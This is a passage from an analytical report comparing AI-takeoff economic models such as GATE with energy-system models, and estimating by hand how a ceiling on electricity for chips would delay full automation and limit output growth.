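Another extension shows how little this restrains growth. Korinek and Suh let automation speed up research as well as production, and output then grows to infinity in finite time once enough tasks are automated. In the simplest case, where past discoveries make new ones neither easier nor harder, this happens when the automated shares of research tasks and production tasks add up to more than 100%. Automating half of production and 60% of research would be enough. Korinek and Suh do not combine this extension with a fixed factor, though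 they expect fixed factors to hold back both production and research eventually. If a fixed input has a 10% share in both activities and half of production is automated, a hand calculation shows that the threshold for research rises from 50% to just over 61%. Past that point output explodes as before. An energy limit represented in this way postpones the explosion slightly, whereas a real limit on power would stop it.

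Korinek and Suh come closer to modeling a practical shortage when they treat computing as specific capital, meaning equipment that people cannot reuse for another purpose. When AI suddenly becomes capable of many new tasks, there is too little computing to perform them. Computing then earns a very high return, so all new investment goes into it until its return falls to match that of other capital. The same reasoning would apply to power stations, which people cannot convert into chips. In their model, the shortage ends because people can always build more computing capacity, and its length depends on how much they save. The length of an electricity shortage would depend at least as much on permits, equipment and construction as on saving.

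### Restrepo and Bara: computing with or without a limit

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo wrote *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) about an economy in which AI can do any human task if it has enough computing. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, restates the central equation:

work done on a task = human labour + computing assigned to the task ÷ α

Here α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human work, and is unrelated to Korinek and Suh's exponent. The computing assigned to all tasks cannot exceed the total, Q. Over time machines take over all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, wages converge to the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero as Q expands.

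These equations do not include electricity, but they could easily represent the limit that a power ceiling sets on computing as a maximum value of Q, or Q_max.

Whether Q has a limit matters a lot to workers. In the simplest version, where every task can be automated and a digital worker does exactly the work of a person, labour's share of income is 1 / (1 + the number of digital workers per person). People therefore keep a tenth of income if power allows only nine digital workers per person, and almost nothing if computing is unlimited. Korinek and Suh get a similar result with their fixed factor, since a limit on capital leaves labour with a share above zero, even though wages are low and growth has stopped.

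Bara adds Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, take machines far more computing than logic or arithmetic does. He gives physical tasks a much higher α than cognitive ones. If essential physical work needs more computing than the economy will ever have, people go on doing some of it. His proof that labour keeps a constant share of income is for a different case, in which computing is unlimited but some physical task costs an infinite amount to automate. (His abstract describes that result as applying to finite computing.)

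Bara's paper mentions energy only as a possible reason for the infinite cost, listing "energy or real-time constraints in robotics" as examples of fundamental limits. Energy does not seem to justify an infinite cost, because a human body does all these tasks on roughly 100 watts. A robot might need a hundred times more power and be uneconomic for decades, but its cost would still be finite. Bara accepts that the outcome depends on whether the cost is infinite or only extremely large.

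Bara's numerical example makes the transition look much longer than his own figures support. He puts the world's AI computing in 2025 at about 10²² FLOP per second, but starts the example at 10²² FLOP per year. The correct starting point is about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year, which matches the estimate *GATE* cites for all AI hardware. Bara says the common time unit is a normalisation that doesn't change the direction of his results, which is true, but it does change the dates. The physical task in his example needs 10³⁰ FLOP per year, which his path reaches after 92 years and the corrected path reaches in less than six.

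The example has a workforce of only about 500,000 people. With the world's 3.6 billion workers, each working 2,000 hours a year at Bara's figure for physical tasks, machines would need 7.2 × 10³³ FLOP a year to do all their work. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, that would take about 230 terawatts, 14 times humanity's present energy use. If chips became a hundred times more energy-efficient, it would take 2.3 terawatts, and a ceiling of one terawatt for chips would leave more than half of the work to people. Bara's figures for physical tasks are rough and cover only the computing, not the energy needed to move a robot's arms and wheels. Even so, his distinction between finite and unlimited computing depends on how much power is available.

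### Forethought: an estimate that counts joules

Research on the physical limits of computing represents energy explicitly, but it is usually separate from economic models. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* starts from the energy efficiency of current hardware, about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That is ten times the round figure this report uses for GATE's starting year, probably in part because Forethought counts low-precision operations. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, and an operation on 8-bit numbers erases roughly ten bits. The paper therefore estimates that ordinary computing could reach at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude above today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed this limit.

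Forethought also estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude before running short of energy captured on Earth, and by roughly nine more if solar collectors in space captured all the sun's output. Increasing the 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025 by five orders of magnitude would give 3,000 terawatts, nearly 200 times humanity's present energy use. With the efficiency gains included, computing on Earth could grow by more than eleven orders of magnitude.

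*GATE* bases its heat limit on an efficiency of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, about 7,500 times lower than Forethought's figure. This is the theoretical maximum for the type of transistor in current chips. Both estimates describe eventual physical limits and do not include how fast anyone could build the power supply.

### The models compared

Some of these models could represent scarce power with just a new value for an existing parameter, while others would need an additional equation.

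| Model | Treatment of energy | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Folded into cost, apart from a distant heat limit | The limit on usable computing, which would have to follow the power supply year by year |
| Davidson | Folded into cost, through FLOP per dollar and rental prices | A new variable for FLOP per joule, and a cap on the computing that can run |
| Korinek and Suh, main model | Absent | The growth rate g of the automation index, which would have to depend on power |
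| Korinek and Suh, business-as-usual scenario | Absent | The 1% of remaining tasks automated each year |
| Korinek and Suh, fixed factor | Explicit only as part of a general fixed input, M; power plants count as capital | The amount and share of M, plus a link from M to the automation index |
| Restrepo, as restated by Bara | Absent | The upper limit on total computing, Q_max |
| Bara | Absent as a variable; one of the reasons given for infinite automation costs | Q_max, and a finite α for every physical task |
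| Forethought | Explicit, but without an economy | The speed at which energy supply can grow |

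## Energy models that include AI computing

Energy economists' models represent power stations, fuels and electricity prices in detail, and treat data centres as one source of electricity demand among many. They include the energy needed per unit of computing, which takeoff models lack, but mostly leave out the feedback loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more AI.

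### Computing service and energy per FLOP

The Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM) is an integrated assessment model that climate researchers use to project energy, land use and emissions over decades. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added an AI computing sector to GCAM and ran it for the United States. One equation gives the sector's electricity use:

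E = S × γ

S is the computing service the economy buys in a year, in FLOP. γ is the energy used per FLOP, including cooling, networking and storage, so it is the inverse of a whole data centre's energy efficiency.

GCAM calculates S from income and price. The central income elasticity is 2.5, so a 1% rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 2.5%. The central price elasticity is −0.7, so a 1% rise in price reduces demand by 0.7%. Both are educated guesses that Kim and colleagues based on research into comparable services. For the price elasticity, they used studies of internet services and Bitcoin adoption.

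They ran three paths for γ:

- **Fixed:** γ stays at 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per FLOP. (The paper gives the figure in exajoules per 10²⁴ FLOP and treats that unit as equal to joules per FLOP, but the two differ by a factor of a million.)
- **Slow:** performance improves by about 180% per decade, or 11% a year.
- **Rapid:** performance doubles every 2.34 years, or 34% a year, until 2035 and then levels off.

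With γ fixed, AI data centres in the United States use about 420 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10% of the country's electricity. Their average draw is 48 gigawatts in 2030 and 95 gigawatts in 2050. The slow path reduces demand by a limited amount. The rapid path reduces it so much that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and use it only as a stress test.

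The rapid path's efficiency gains are plausible, because AI chips have recently improved faster, by about 40% a year. The weak point is more likely S. In the fixed case, electricity use doubles between 2030 and 2050, so computing must double too, growing about 3.5% a year. Almost any real improvement in efficiency will outpace that growth. By contrast, AI 2027 projects that computing will grow 2.25-fold a year.

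Whether efficiency or demand wins depends on a comparison of growth rates. If prices change little, electricity use rises when

income elasticity × growth of income > growth of energy efficiency

For an economy growing 2% a year, the income elasticity at which demand growth offsets efficiency gains is about 5 on the slow efficiency path and 15 on the rapid one, by a hand calculation. The GCAM runs show the same pattern, with demand growth outpacing efficiency gains at moderate income elasticities on the slow path but only at very high ones on the rapid path. Once efficiency stops improving, any growth in demand raises electricity use. Rapid gains that level off in 2035 can therefore lead to higher electricity use later than slow gains that continue. Kim and colleagues find that such differences can shift the date when demand growth overtakes efficiency gains by decades.

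Efficiency gains have kept computing's electricity use well below forecasts before. *Feeding the Machine*, by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, cites a 1999 magazine article predicting that computers and the internet would use nearly half of America's electricity within a decade, but by the mid-2000s they used only a few per cent. Part of the later efficiency improvement came from companies moving their computing out of small, underused server rooms into large data centres, which they can do only once.

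Kim and colleagues also varied each elasticity separately with γ fixed. Raising the income elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increased mid-century electricity demand by about 150%, to roughly 2,100 TWh. Varying the price elasticity between −0.2 and −1.2 changed demand by at most 5%, and they conclude that price-based policies would have limited effect.

That conclusion goes further than the runs support, because the price of the service probably hardly changed in them. Shifting the price elasticity by 0.5 changes demand by 5% if that price has changed by about 10%. None of the runs included a power shortage, which could raise the price of electricity many times over.

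GCAM's S is also a poor substitute for GATE's compute stock. Dividing 420 TWh by γ gives about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the United States in 2030, a fifteenth of what the world's AI hardware could perform in 2023 by an estimate Epoch AI cites. γ is about 30 times higher than the energy efficiency assumed earlier for 2025 chips implies, probably because one of its sources is a study of scientific supercomputers, which run more demanding operations. Kim and colleagues then doubled γ so that total electricity use matched observed statistics. The electricity figures are therefore reasonable for the near term, but the FLOP figures are not comparable with those in a takeoff model.

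### The IMF's model of AI and electricity prices

GCAM has markets for energy but takes economic growth as given. *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, uses IMF-ENV, a model that also calculates economic output. IMF-ENV is a computable general equilibrium model, which means it simulates all the markets in an economy together and finds the prices at which supply equals demand. It covers 25 regions and 36 sectors, includes eight ways of generating electricity, and runs to 2030 in this study.

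The AI scenario begins with forecasts from McKinsey and JP Morgan, in which data centres' power demand grows by 22% a year in the United States (from 178 TWh in 2024 to 606 TWh in 2030), 13% in Europe and 10% in China. Bogmans and colleagues then raise the productivity of the information technology sector until its electricity use matches these forecasts. The forecast of electricity demand therefore determines how productive AI makes the sector, which reverses the usual order of cause and effect.

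If power companies can expand freely under current policies, the effects by 2030 are small:

| Change from a baseline without the AI boom | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total electricity supply | +8% (525 TWh) | +3% (145 TWh) | +2% (237 TWh) |
| Electricity price | +0.9% | +0.45% | +0.35% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | +5.5% | +3.7% | +1.2% |
| Electricity price if supply responds weakly | +8.6% | +3.6% | +5.3% |

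World output grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster between 2025 and 2030. Global emissions in 2030 are 1.2% higher, and the extra emissions over the period total 1.7 billion tonnes. Subsidies for renewable energy would cut that total to 1.3 billion. (The paper's abstract links the 5.5% and 1.2% rises in emissions to restricted supply, but in the results they come from the case without restrictions.)

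For the weak-supply case, Bogmans and colleagues limit the growth of solar and wind power to its average rate over the past five years and hold investment in transmission and distribution at its baseline level. The grid restriction raises prices more than the limit on solar and wind.

When supply is restricted, the AI sector's expansion also draws electricity away from other industries. In the United States, energy-intensive manufacturing grows 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in the baseline, which takes 0.1 points off the growth of the whole economy. The AI sector can outbid manufacturers because electricity is only 4% of its costs in the 2030 simulation, so an 8.6% rise in the electricity price adds about 0.3% to its costs.

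An 8.6% rise is probably closer to a cautious estimate than a worst case, because the model's restrictions slow the growth of supply but never stop it, and grid investment still increases in the baseline. However, the model requires every new power station to connect to the grid, even though some data-centre operators are building their own power stations. Bogmans and colleagues expect that large AI companies could overcome many of the supply problems.

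The IMF's scenario adds 907 TWh of supply in the three regions, an average of about 100 gigawatts. The path calculated by hand from GATE's adjustment cost reaches 270 gigawatts worldwide in 2030. These amounts differ by less than a factor of three, but growth exceeds 20% a year in GATE's default run, while the IMF's scenario adds half a percentage point.

In GATE, computing automates work throughout the economy, whereas Bogmans and colleagues describe their focus as "AI production rather than adoption or task automation". In their model, AI makes the information technology sector more productive, and other sectors gain only from that sector's cheaper output. Their forecasts of power demand are also for an economy that keeps growing at about its present rate. With GATE's growth, there would be far more money to spend on computing, and the rest of the economy would need more electricity too.

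### Constant growth and physical limits

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) asked when growing energy demand would run into physical limits. They assumed constant growth of 15% a year for AI's energy demand, the rate at which data centres' electricity use grew over the past five years, and 2% a year for all other demand.

The time until any limit is

years = k ÷ growth rate

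For limits on the rate of energy use, k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present demand. For a stock of fuel, k also depends slightly on the growth rate. The table shows the results when all energy demand grows at a single rate.

| Limit | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat that would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C | 333 | 67 |
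| All fuel on Earth, mostly deuterium in seawater for nuclear fusion | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's entire output | 1,020 | 204 |

Under exponential growth, the time to reach a limit depends on the logarithm of the resource's size, so demand reaches the limits of even huge resources fairly soon. At 15% growth, a limit ten times lower arrives only 15 years sooner. The growth rate therefore matters far more than the size of the resource, and Nachtrieb and Smith do not explain why AI's energy demand would keep growing at 15% for a century.

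Nachtrieb and Smith's dates in the 15% column are also too early for an AI boom, because the calculation applies AI's growth rate to all human energy use. Data centres use about 1.5% of electricity, and AI accounts for only part of that. They correct for this in another simulation that tracks AI and other demand separately. In that simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100, and the deuterium runs out around 2200. They also expect AI's electricity use to match all other electricity use by about 2050, but their growth rates imply the late 2050s.

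Power stations in the simulation take time to build, and they wear out, but supply keeps up with demand until the fuel is gone. The discussion lists rising electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of training data as things that could slow growth, but the calculations leave them out. A takeoff lasting five or ten years would end long before any limit in the table mattered. Grid connections and construction times could matter that soon, but they do not limit growth in this model.

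### Feedback from AI to the economy

For a better account of why AI's demand grows, Nachtrieb and Smith refer to work by Jennifer Turliuk and John Sterman. Sterman directs MIT's research group in system dynamics, a method that represents a system as stocks, flows and feedback loops. *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) presents a framework that includes AI's effect on economic growth, the delays before AI can help reduce emissions, and rebound effects, in which efficiency savings lead people to use more.

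In July 2026 this framework became part of En-ROADS, a climate simulator that MIT Sloan and the non-profit Climate Interactive develop together. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* gives the basic relation:

data-centre electricity = population × output per person × computing per unit of output × energy per unit of computing

Computing per unit of output depends on use and experience rather than following a fixed trend. It rises as people use AI more and find new uses for it, and as experience makes computing cheaper. Experience also reduces the energy needed per unit of computing. A setting called the progress ratio controls how fast this happens. At 0.8, each doubling of data-centre capacity cuts the energy needed per unit of computing in new data centres by 20%.

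The feedback loop most similar to GATE's is the "AI Economic Boost", in which AI raises productivity across the economy and higher output increases the demand for computing. The boost is zero by default because estimates of its size and timing vary so much, according to Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs*. Users can set its maximum size and how long it takes to arrive.

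With the boost at zero, data centres use about 810 TWh in 2026 and nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100, which is growth of about 2.9% a year. The 2026 figure is high next to the International Energy Agency's estimate of 485 TWh for 2025. At the 15% a year that Nachtrieb and Smith assume, data centres would reach 6,500 TWh around 2040.

AI's boost to economic output matters much more for the climate than data centres' emissions. According to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), AI's own emissions add about 0.1 °C of warming by 2100. If AI eventually makes world output 25% larger, the economy uses more energy of every kind, and warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 °C to 3.6 °C. Sterman calls this the indirect rebound effect.

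MIT Sloan also reports that cutting AI's energy use per unit of computing by three-quarters would barely change warming. It attributes this to the direct rebound effect, in which cheaper computing leads people to use more of it. Rebound may be large, but this result doesn't show that, because if AI's own emissions add only 0.1 °C, even eliminating AI's energy use would avoid at most that much warming.

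A 25% gain in output over several decades is only slightly more than the growth of GATE's default economy in 2027 alone. En-ROADS also doesn't model task automation, so extra output can't make AI more capable as it does in GATE. The boost stops growing when it reaches the maximum the user sets.

En-ROADS represents scarce power only through cost. It is a global model without regional grids or local electricity prices. Özgün and colleagues at DNV, a Norwegian company that advises the energy industry, built a system-dynamics model that directly limits the number of data centres. For each year from 1980 to 2060, it calculates how many data centres the industry wants to build and allows only the fraction that chip supply and the power grid can support. Revenue from selling computing feeds back into the number the industry wants.

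This is close to a power ceiling, though it restricts new construction and not the total power in use. Özgün and colleagues conclude that grid constraints could become a bottleneck and that AI will overtake general computing in data centres in the 2030s, but they don't expect runaway energy demand. That last conclusion depends on their model of demand, which is based on the number of internet users, the price and quality of the service and how readily people adopt it, and not on how much human work AI can do.

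### What each kind of model leaves out

GATE has automation without a power supply, and the energy models have a power supply without automation.

| Model | Is AI demand set from outside? | Does AI automate work and so raise investment in computing and power? | Can scarce power hold AI back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | No, a planner chooses it | Yes for computing; power has no variable | Only through a distant heat limit |
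| GCAM with AI, by Kim and colleagues | Partly: the model calculates it from income and price, but income and both elasticities are inputs | No | Only through the price of electricity |
| IMF-ENV, by Bogmans and colleagues | Yes, from forecasts of data-centre power demand | No; AI raises productivity in one sector | Hardly: AI outbids other industries |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | Yes, 15% growth a year | No | Yes, when physical resources run out |
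| En-ROADS | Partly: it depends on output, cost and experience | No, but an optional boost to output increases demand for computing | Only through cost |
| DNV, by Özgün and colleagues | Partly: it depends on price and quality, and the number of internet users is an input | No; revenue from computing funds more data centres | Yes, through a limit on new data centres |

Energy models and AI takeoff models can both be reasonable given their own assumptions and still differ on almost every result. If growth stays close to its present rate, the energy models are a good guide to prices and emissions. If AI begins to replace workers on a large scale, the energy models' income paths and elasticities are wrong from the first year, because they describe economies that grow by a few per cent a year.

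### What joining them would require

A joint model would have to pass results in both directions between an energy model and a takeoff model. GATE can serve as the takeoff model because it calculates a compute stock and world output for each year.

| Result | From | To | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stock | GATE | Energy model | Replaces S, the computing service |
| World output | GATE | Energy model | Replaces the income path, which sets all other energy demand |
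| Price of electricity | Energy model | GATE | A new cost of running each FLOP |
| Electricity available to AI | Energy model | GATE | A limit on the compute stock that can run |
| Spending on power stations and grids | Energy model | GATE | Money that the planner can't spend on chips |

Both halves also need the same path for energy per FLOP, because an error there can be large enough to determine the result regardless of the economics. With the fixed γ from Kim and colleagues, the compute stock on the hand-calculated GATE path would need about 760 exajoules in 2030, more than all the energy humanity uses today. With the chip efficiencies assumed for that path, it needs 8.5 exajoules.

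Feeding GATE's output into GCAM would change whether efficiency gains outpace demand for computing. At 2% economic growth, AI's electricity use falls on the rapid efficiency path unless the income elasticity is above 15. At 20% growth, that threshold drops to about 1.6, the lowest value that Kim and colleagues tested. With their central value of 2.5, demand for computing would grow by 58% a year, and AI's electricity use would rise by about 17% a year even on the rapid path, whose efficiency gains look implausibly large in GCAM.

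GATE and the energy model would have to run in turn until neither model's results changed. GATE would produce a first path for computing and output, the energy model would calculate the price of electricity and how much of it AI could use, and GATE would then recalculate its path with that information. Economists often link models this way, but three features of these two models make it difficult.

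GATE has no prices, so comparing the planner's need for electricity with that of a steelworks or a household would require calculating how much output the planner would give up for one more kilowatt-hour. The energy model could then use this amount, called a shadow price, as AI's bid for electricity.

GATE's planner also knows the future in its default version, while IMF-ENV solves one period at a time. If a shortage were coming in 2029, GATE's planner would order power stations in 2025, but firms in IMF-ENV would respond only when the price rose. Joining the models without resolving this difference would combine two assumptions about how well investors anticipate AI, and the size of a shortage depends heavily on which one is right.

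GCAM and GATE also use different time steps. GCAM normally advances five years at a time, and the compute stock grows 33-fold over five years on the hand-calculated GATE path. A shortage could begin and end between two GCAM steps.

Neither kind of model accounts for the possibility that AI could speed up the construction of power stations and transmission lines. This work needs engineers, builders and officials who process permits, and in GATE digital workers gradually take over such tasks. If they sped up construction, the supply of electricity would grow faster as automation advanced. To capture this, the energy models would need to treat digital workers as an input to building power plants, instead of using a build rate based on the past five years. If physical construction is among the last tasks that AI learns to do, though, a shortage would begin while people were still doing the building.

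## What a ceiling on power supply would change

GATE already has an equation that could hold a power ceiling. It caps usable computing at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year because computers give off heat, and this cap stays the same throughout a simulation. A cap that follows the power supply would instead be:

cap on usable computing (FLOP per year) = power for chips (watts) × energy efficiency (FLOP per joule) × seconds in a year

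Epoch AI does not appear to have published a run of GATE with a limit of this kind. The results below are hand calculations from GATE's equations, not output from the model.

### Replacing the heat limit

The new cap gives a realistic figure for present-day compute. Chips account for about 12 of the 30 gigawatts that the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, those 12 gigawatts support 3.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, close to the 3 × 10²⁹ that Epoch AI cites for all AI hardware.

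Users of the interactive version can't set a realistic ceiling on power supply. The lowest heat limit they can choose is 8.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP a year, which *GATE* derives from humanity's entire present energy use and chips much more efficient than today's. That is still almost 9,000 times the compute stock that the hand-calculated default path reaches in 2030.

The shape of the cap would also have to change. GATE reduces usable computing gradually as the stock approaches the limit:

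usable computing = Q ÷ (Q ÷ cap + 1)

This formula would leave a third of the chips idle even if the power supply could run twice the stock Q. Since a real chip either has power or doesn't, a better rule is that usable computing equals the stock or the cap, whichever is smaller.

The cap depends on the average energy efficiency of all installed chips, which lags behind that of the newest ones. Suppose the power supply is fixed, 30% of it becomes free each year as old chips retire, and new chips become 35% more energy-efficient each year. The average chip is then half as efficient as a new one, which puts it a little over two years behind. The average still improves by 35% a year, so the lag lowers the cap but doesn't slow its growth. A planner could narrow the gap by scrapping old chips early to free their power for better ones.

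### How long full automation would take

Once the stock reaches the ceiling, buying more chips no longer helps, and three other rates set the pace:

growth of effective compute ≈ growth of power + growth of energy efficiency + growth of software

How much a ceiling on power supply changes the date of full automation depends on how much more effective compute the economy needs. For GATE, a reasonable figure is five orders of magnitude. The model's final training run needs 10³⁴ effective FLOP if AI then uses as much inference as possible. The stock of effective compute starts at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, so it must grow 100,000-fold before a third of a year's computing is enough for that run.

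If chips and software both double every year, effective compute grows fourfold a year, and a gain of five orders of magnitude takes 8.3 years. (The number of years is 5 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.) GATE's software also starts out roughly doubling each year, at a rate of 70% compounded continuously. If software keeps doubling but power is fixed and energy efficiency rises 35% a year, slightly below the recent rate of 40%, effective compute grows 2.7-fold a year and the same gain takes 11.6 years. The ceiling delays the gain by a little over three years.

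That delay is probably too short, because the estimate assumes software keeps doubling. In GATE, each tenfold improvement in software roughly halves the rate of further progress for the same research spending, and progress slows again as software nears its maximum. With the default settings and a research budget of $1 trillion a year (200 times the starting level), software would improve tenfold in under three years and a hundredfold in about eleven.

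Software progress could also depend on the power supply. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that computing limits how many experiments researchers can run. An estimate they cite for OpenAI implies that software would grow about 95% as fast as the computing available for experiments. If so, a power ceiling would slow software as well as hardware.

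| What happens to software | Years if chips double every year | Years if power is fixed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 8.3 | 11.6 | 3 years |
| Follows GATE's equation, with $1 trillion a year of research | 10 | 20 | 9 years |
| Grows 95% as fast as computing | 8.5 | 20 | 11 years |
| Has no gains left | 17 | 38 | 22 years |

A power ceiling removes one source of growth, so the delay is longest when the others are weak, as in the extreme case in the last row. If software instead tripled every year, effective compute would grow as fast under a fixed ceiling as it does without one in the first row.

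A higher ceiling would shorten the delay to full automation because growth would slow later. If software doubles every year and the economy can expand its power supply tenfold before reaching the ceiling, full automation takes 9.3 years instead of 11.6. A compute stock that doubles every year while its chips become 35% more energy-efficient needs about 48% more power each year, so the tenfold margin lasts nearly six years. Permanently halving the power supply would delay full automation by about eight months.

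### Three paths for the power supply

Real power supplies grow, so a fixed ceiling is a pessimistic assumption. The next table compares it with a supply that grows by a constant number of gigawatts a year and one that grows by a constant percentage. All three supplies start at 100 gigawatts, and the two growing ones each add 50 gigawatts in the first year. Energy efficiency rises 35% a year in all three cases.

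| Power supply | Power after 10 years | Years to full automation if software doubles yearly | Years if software has no gains left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 GW | 100 GW | 11.6 | 38 |
| Grows by 50 GW a year | 600 GW | 9.8 | 29 |
| Grows by 50% a year | 5,800 GW | 8.2 | 16 |

Power supply growth of 50% a year almost removes the delay, but nobody could sustain it for long. In the last column, the supply would have to reach 74 terawatts before full automation, more than four times humanity's total energy use.

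Adding a constant number of gigawatts each year is probably the most realistic of the three, since factories and construction crews have a limited yearly capacity. This helps a lot at first, but the percentage growth falls as supply rises. Adding 50 gigawatts increases a supply of 100 gigawatts by 50%, but a supply of 600 by only 8%. By then, most further growth has to come from better chips and software.

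The default GATE path calculated earlier also adds roughly 50 gigawatts a year until 2030, so a grid that could keep up with this pace would hardly affect the simulation before then. If the grid could add only 25 gigawatts a year, AI data centres would have about 150 gigawatts in 2030 instead of 270. Effective compute would be a little over half as large, a delay of about six months at the default path's pace. A power shortage of a few years would therefore barely delay full automation in GATE, while one that lasted for decades could delay it by decades.

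### The electricity in GATE's training requirement

GATE's training requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP can be converted into electricity. Maximum use of inference reduces the requirement 316-fold, to 10³⁴. Dividing by software efficiency gives the operations that chips must perform, and dividing by energy efficiency gives joules. At 10¹² FLOP per joule:

| Software gain since 2025 | Operations performed (FLOP) | Electricity for the chips | Time with 100 GW of chips |
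|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 10³² | 28,000 TWh | 32 years |
| 10,000-fold | 10³⁰ | 280 TWh | 4 months |

The first figure is nearly as much electricity as the whole world uses in a year. The second is a little over half of what all data centres used in 2025. Chips ten times more energy-efficient would reduce both figures tenfold, while cooling and other equipment would raise them about 2.5-fold. *GATE* gives a maximum software gain of 10,000-fold in its parameter table but 100,000-fold in the accompanying text. The larger gain would reduce the second figure to 28 TWh.

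Making up for less training with more inference increases the power each digital worker draws. In GATE, an AI system that falls short of a task's training requirement by a factor of N needs N² times as much inference. For the hardest task, a 316-fold shortfall means 100,000 times as much inference. With a 100-fold software gain and 10¹² FLOP per joule, one digital worker on that task would draw 32 megawatts, and 100 gigawatts would support only about 3,000 of them. After a 10,000-fold software gain, each worker would still draw about 320 kilowatts, some 3,000 times as much as a human body.

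Under a power ceiling, AI could reach full automation in GATE's sense and still do very little of the hardest work. The planner would have to keep training AI after that date to reduce the power each digital worker needs. Training with the full 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP would reduce it from 320 kilowatts to 3 watts, but with a 10,000-fold software gain that training would use 88,000 TWh.

All of these figures depend on Cotra's 2020 estimate. GATE allows the requirement to range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, which corresponds to 9 TWh to 880 million TWh at a 100-fold software gain. The low end is about a year's output from a large nuclear reactor, and the high end is thousands of years of present human energy use. The electricity needed for full automation is therefore much more uncertain than anything about the power grid.

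Since 2020, researchers have proposed other ways to estimate the requirement, including Epoch AI's Direct Approach. Epoch uses this method in a forecast that also draws on trends in algorithms, investment and computing costs. With its default settings, the forecast gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. *GATE* also cites a 2024 argument by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. By that estimate, a run of 10³² FLOP could be impractical even with enough electricity, and a run of 10³⁰ would fall within the uncertain range. Better software would relax the limits from both electricity and data movement.

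### What happens to output

Before full automation, a power ceiling slows output growth mainly by slowing the spread of AI to new tasks. In GATE, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about 15 percentage points more of tasks. If chips and software both double every year, the automated share rises by 9 points a year. With fixed power it rises by 6.5 points a year, and with fixed power and no software gains it rises by 2.

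These rates limit economic growth. Under the formula given earlier, when half of all tasks are automated and chips and software double every year, the upper limit on the labour composite rises by about 46% a year. With fixed power it rises by 33%, and with fixed power and no software gains it rises by 10%. Output can grow at the same rates only if ordinary machinery keeps pace and there are enough digital workers for the automated tasks. With half of tasks automated, a fixed power ceiling therefore might not prevent explosive growth on its own, but it would if software also stalled.

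After full automation, the ceiling has a more basic effect. GATE's production function, with default settings and with so many digital workers that human labour hardly matters, becomes:

Y = A × N^0.65 × K^0.35

N is the number of digital workers and K is ordinary capital. Without a ceiling, the planner can use output, Y, to build more of both. Doubling N and K doubles Y, which makes the next doubling possible, so growth sustains itself.

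With a ceiling, money can no longer buy more digital workers once all the power is in use, and N depends only on how much effective compute the power supply supports. K can still grow, but additional machines are worth less and less when there is no additional labour to use them. In the long run K settles at a constant multiple of Y. Replacing K with that multiple and solving for Y gives:

long-run output ∝ N ∝ power × energy efficiency × software efficiency

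The exponents disappear because capital eventually adjusts to the supply of digital workers. Doubling the power supply raises output by 57% at first, and by 100% once capital has adjusted.

Output can then grow only as fast as those three factors combined. If the power supply grew 3% a year and technology stopped improving, the economy would also grow 3% a year, about as fast as today, even though AI could do every job.

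This limit could take a long time to matter. GATE's heat limit allows chips to eventually perform 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, 4,000 times the figure used here for 2025, and software can improve 10,000-fold. Together, these gains could increase effective compute 40 million-fold without more power. If energy efficiency kept improving by 35% a year, that alone could keep growth explosive for nearly 28 years, though progress would almost certainly slow before then. A fixed power supply would therefore end self-sustaining growth, but not necessarily fast growth.

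If money can buy power stations as easily as chips, the self-sustaining loop returns and continues until it reaches another limit, such as land, fuel or the Earth's capacity to shed heat.

### How a planner would prepare for the ceiling

In GATE's default version, the planner knows the future, so it would change its spending before the ceiling arrived. The default path spends $20 trillion a year on computing. Suppose the power supply stops growing in 2030, when the stock of computing is about 10³¹ FLOP a year. Replacing only the chips that wear out would cost about $2 trillion a year, including adjustment costs. Using the gains in energy efficiency would cost more, about $10 trillion in the first year, because the same power could run 35% more computing each year and the planner would have to buy it. That would still free half of the original budget.

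Buying chips before there is power to run them would be especially wasteful. GATE's hardware loses 30% of its capacity a year, so chips that wait two years for a grid connection lose about half of their capacity, and newer chips would by then be more energy-efficient. A planner who foresaw a shortage would delay chip orders until shortly before the power became available.

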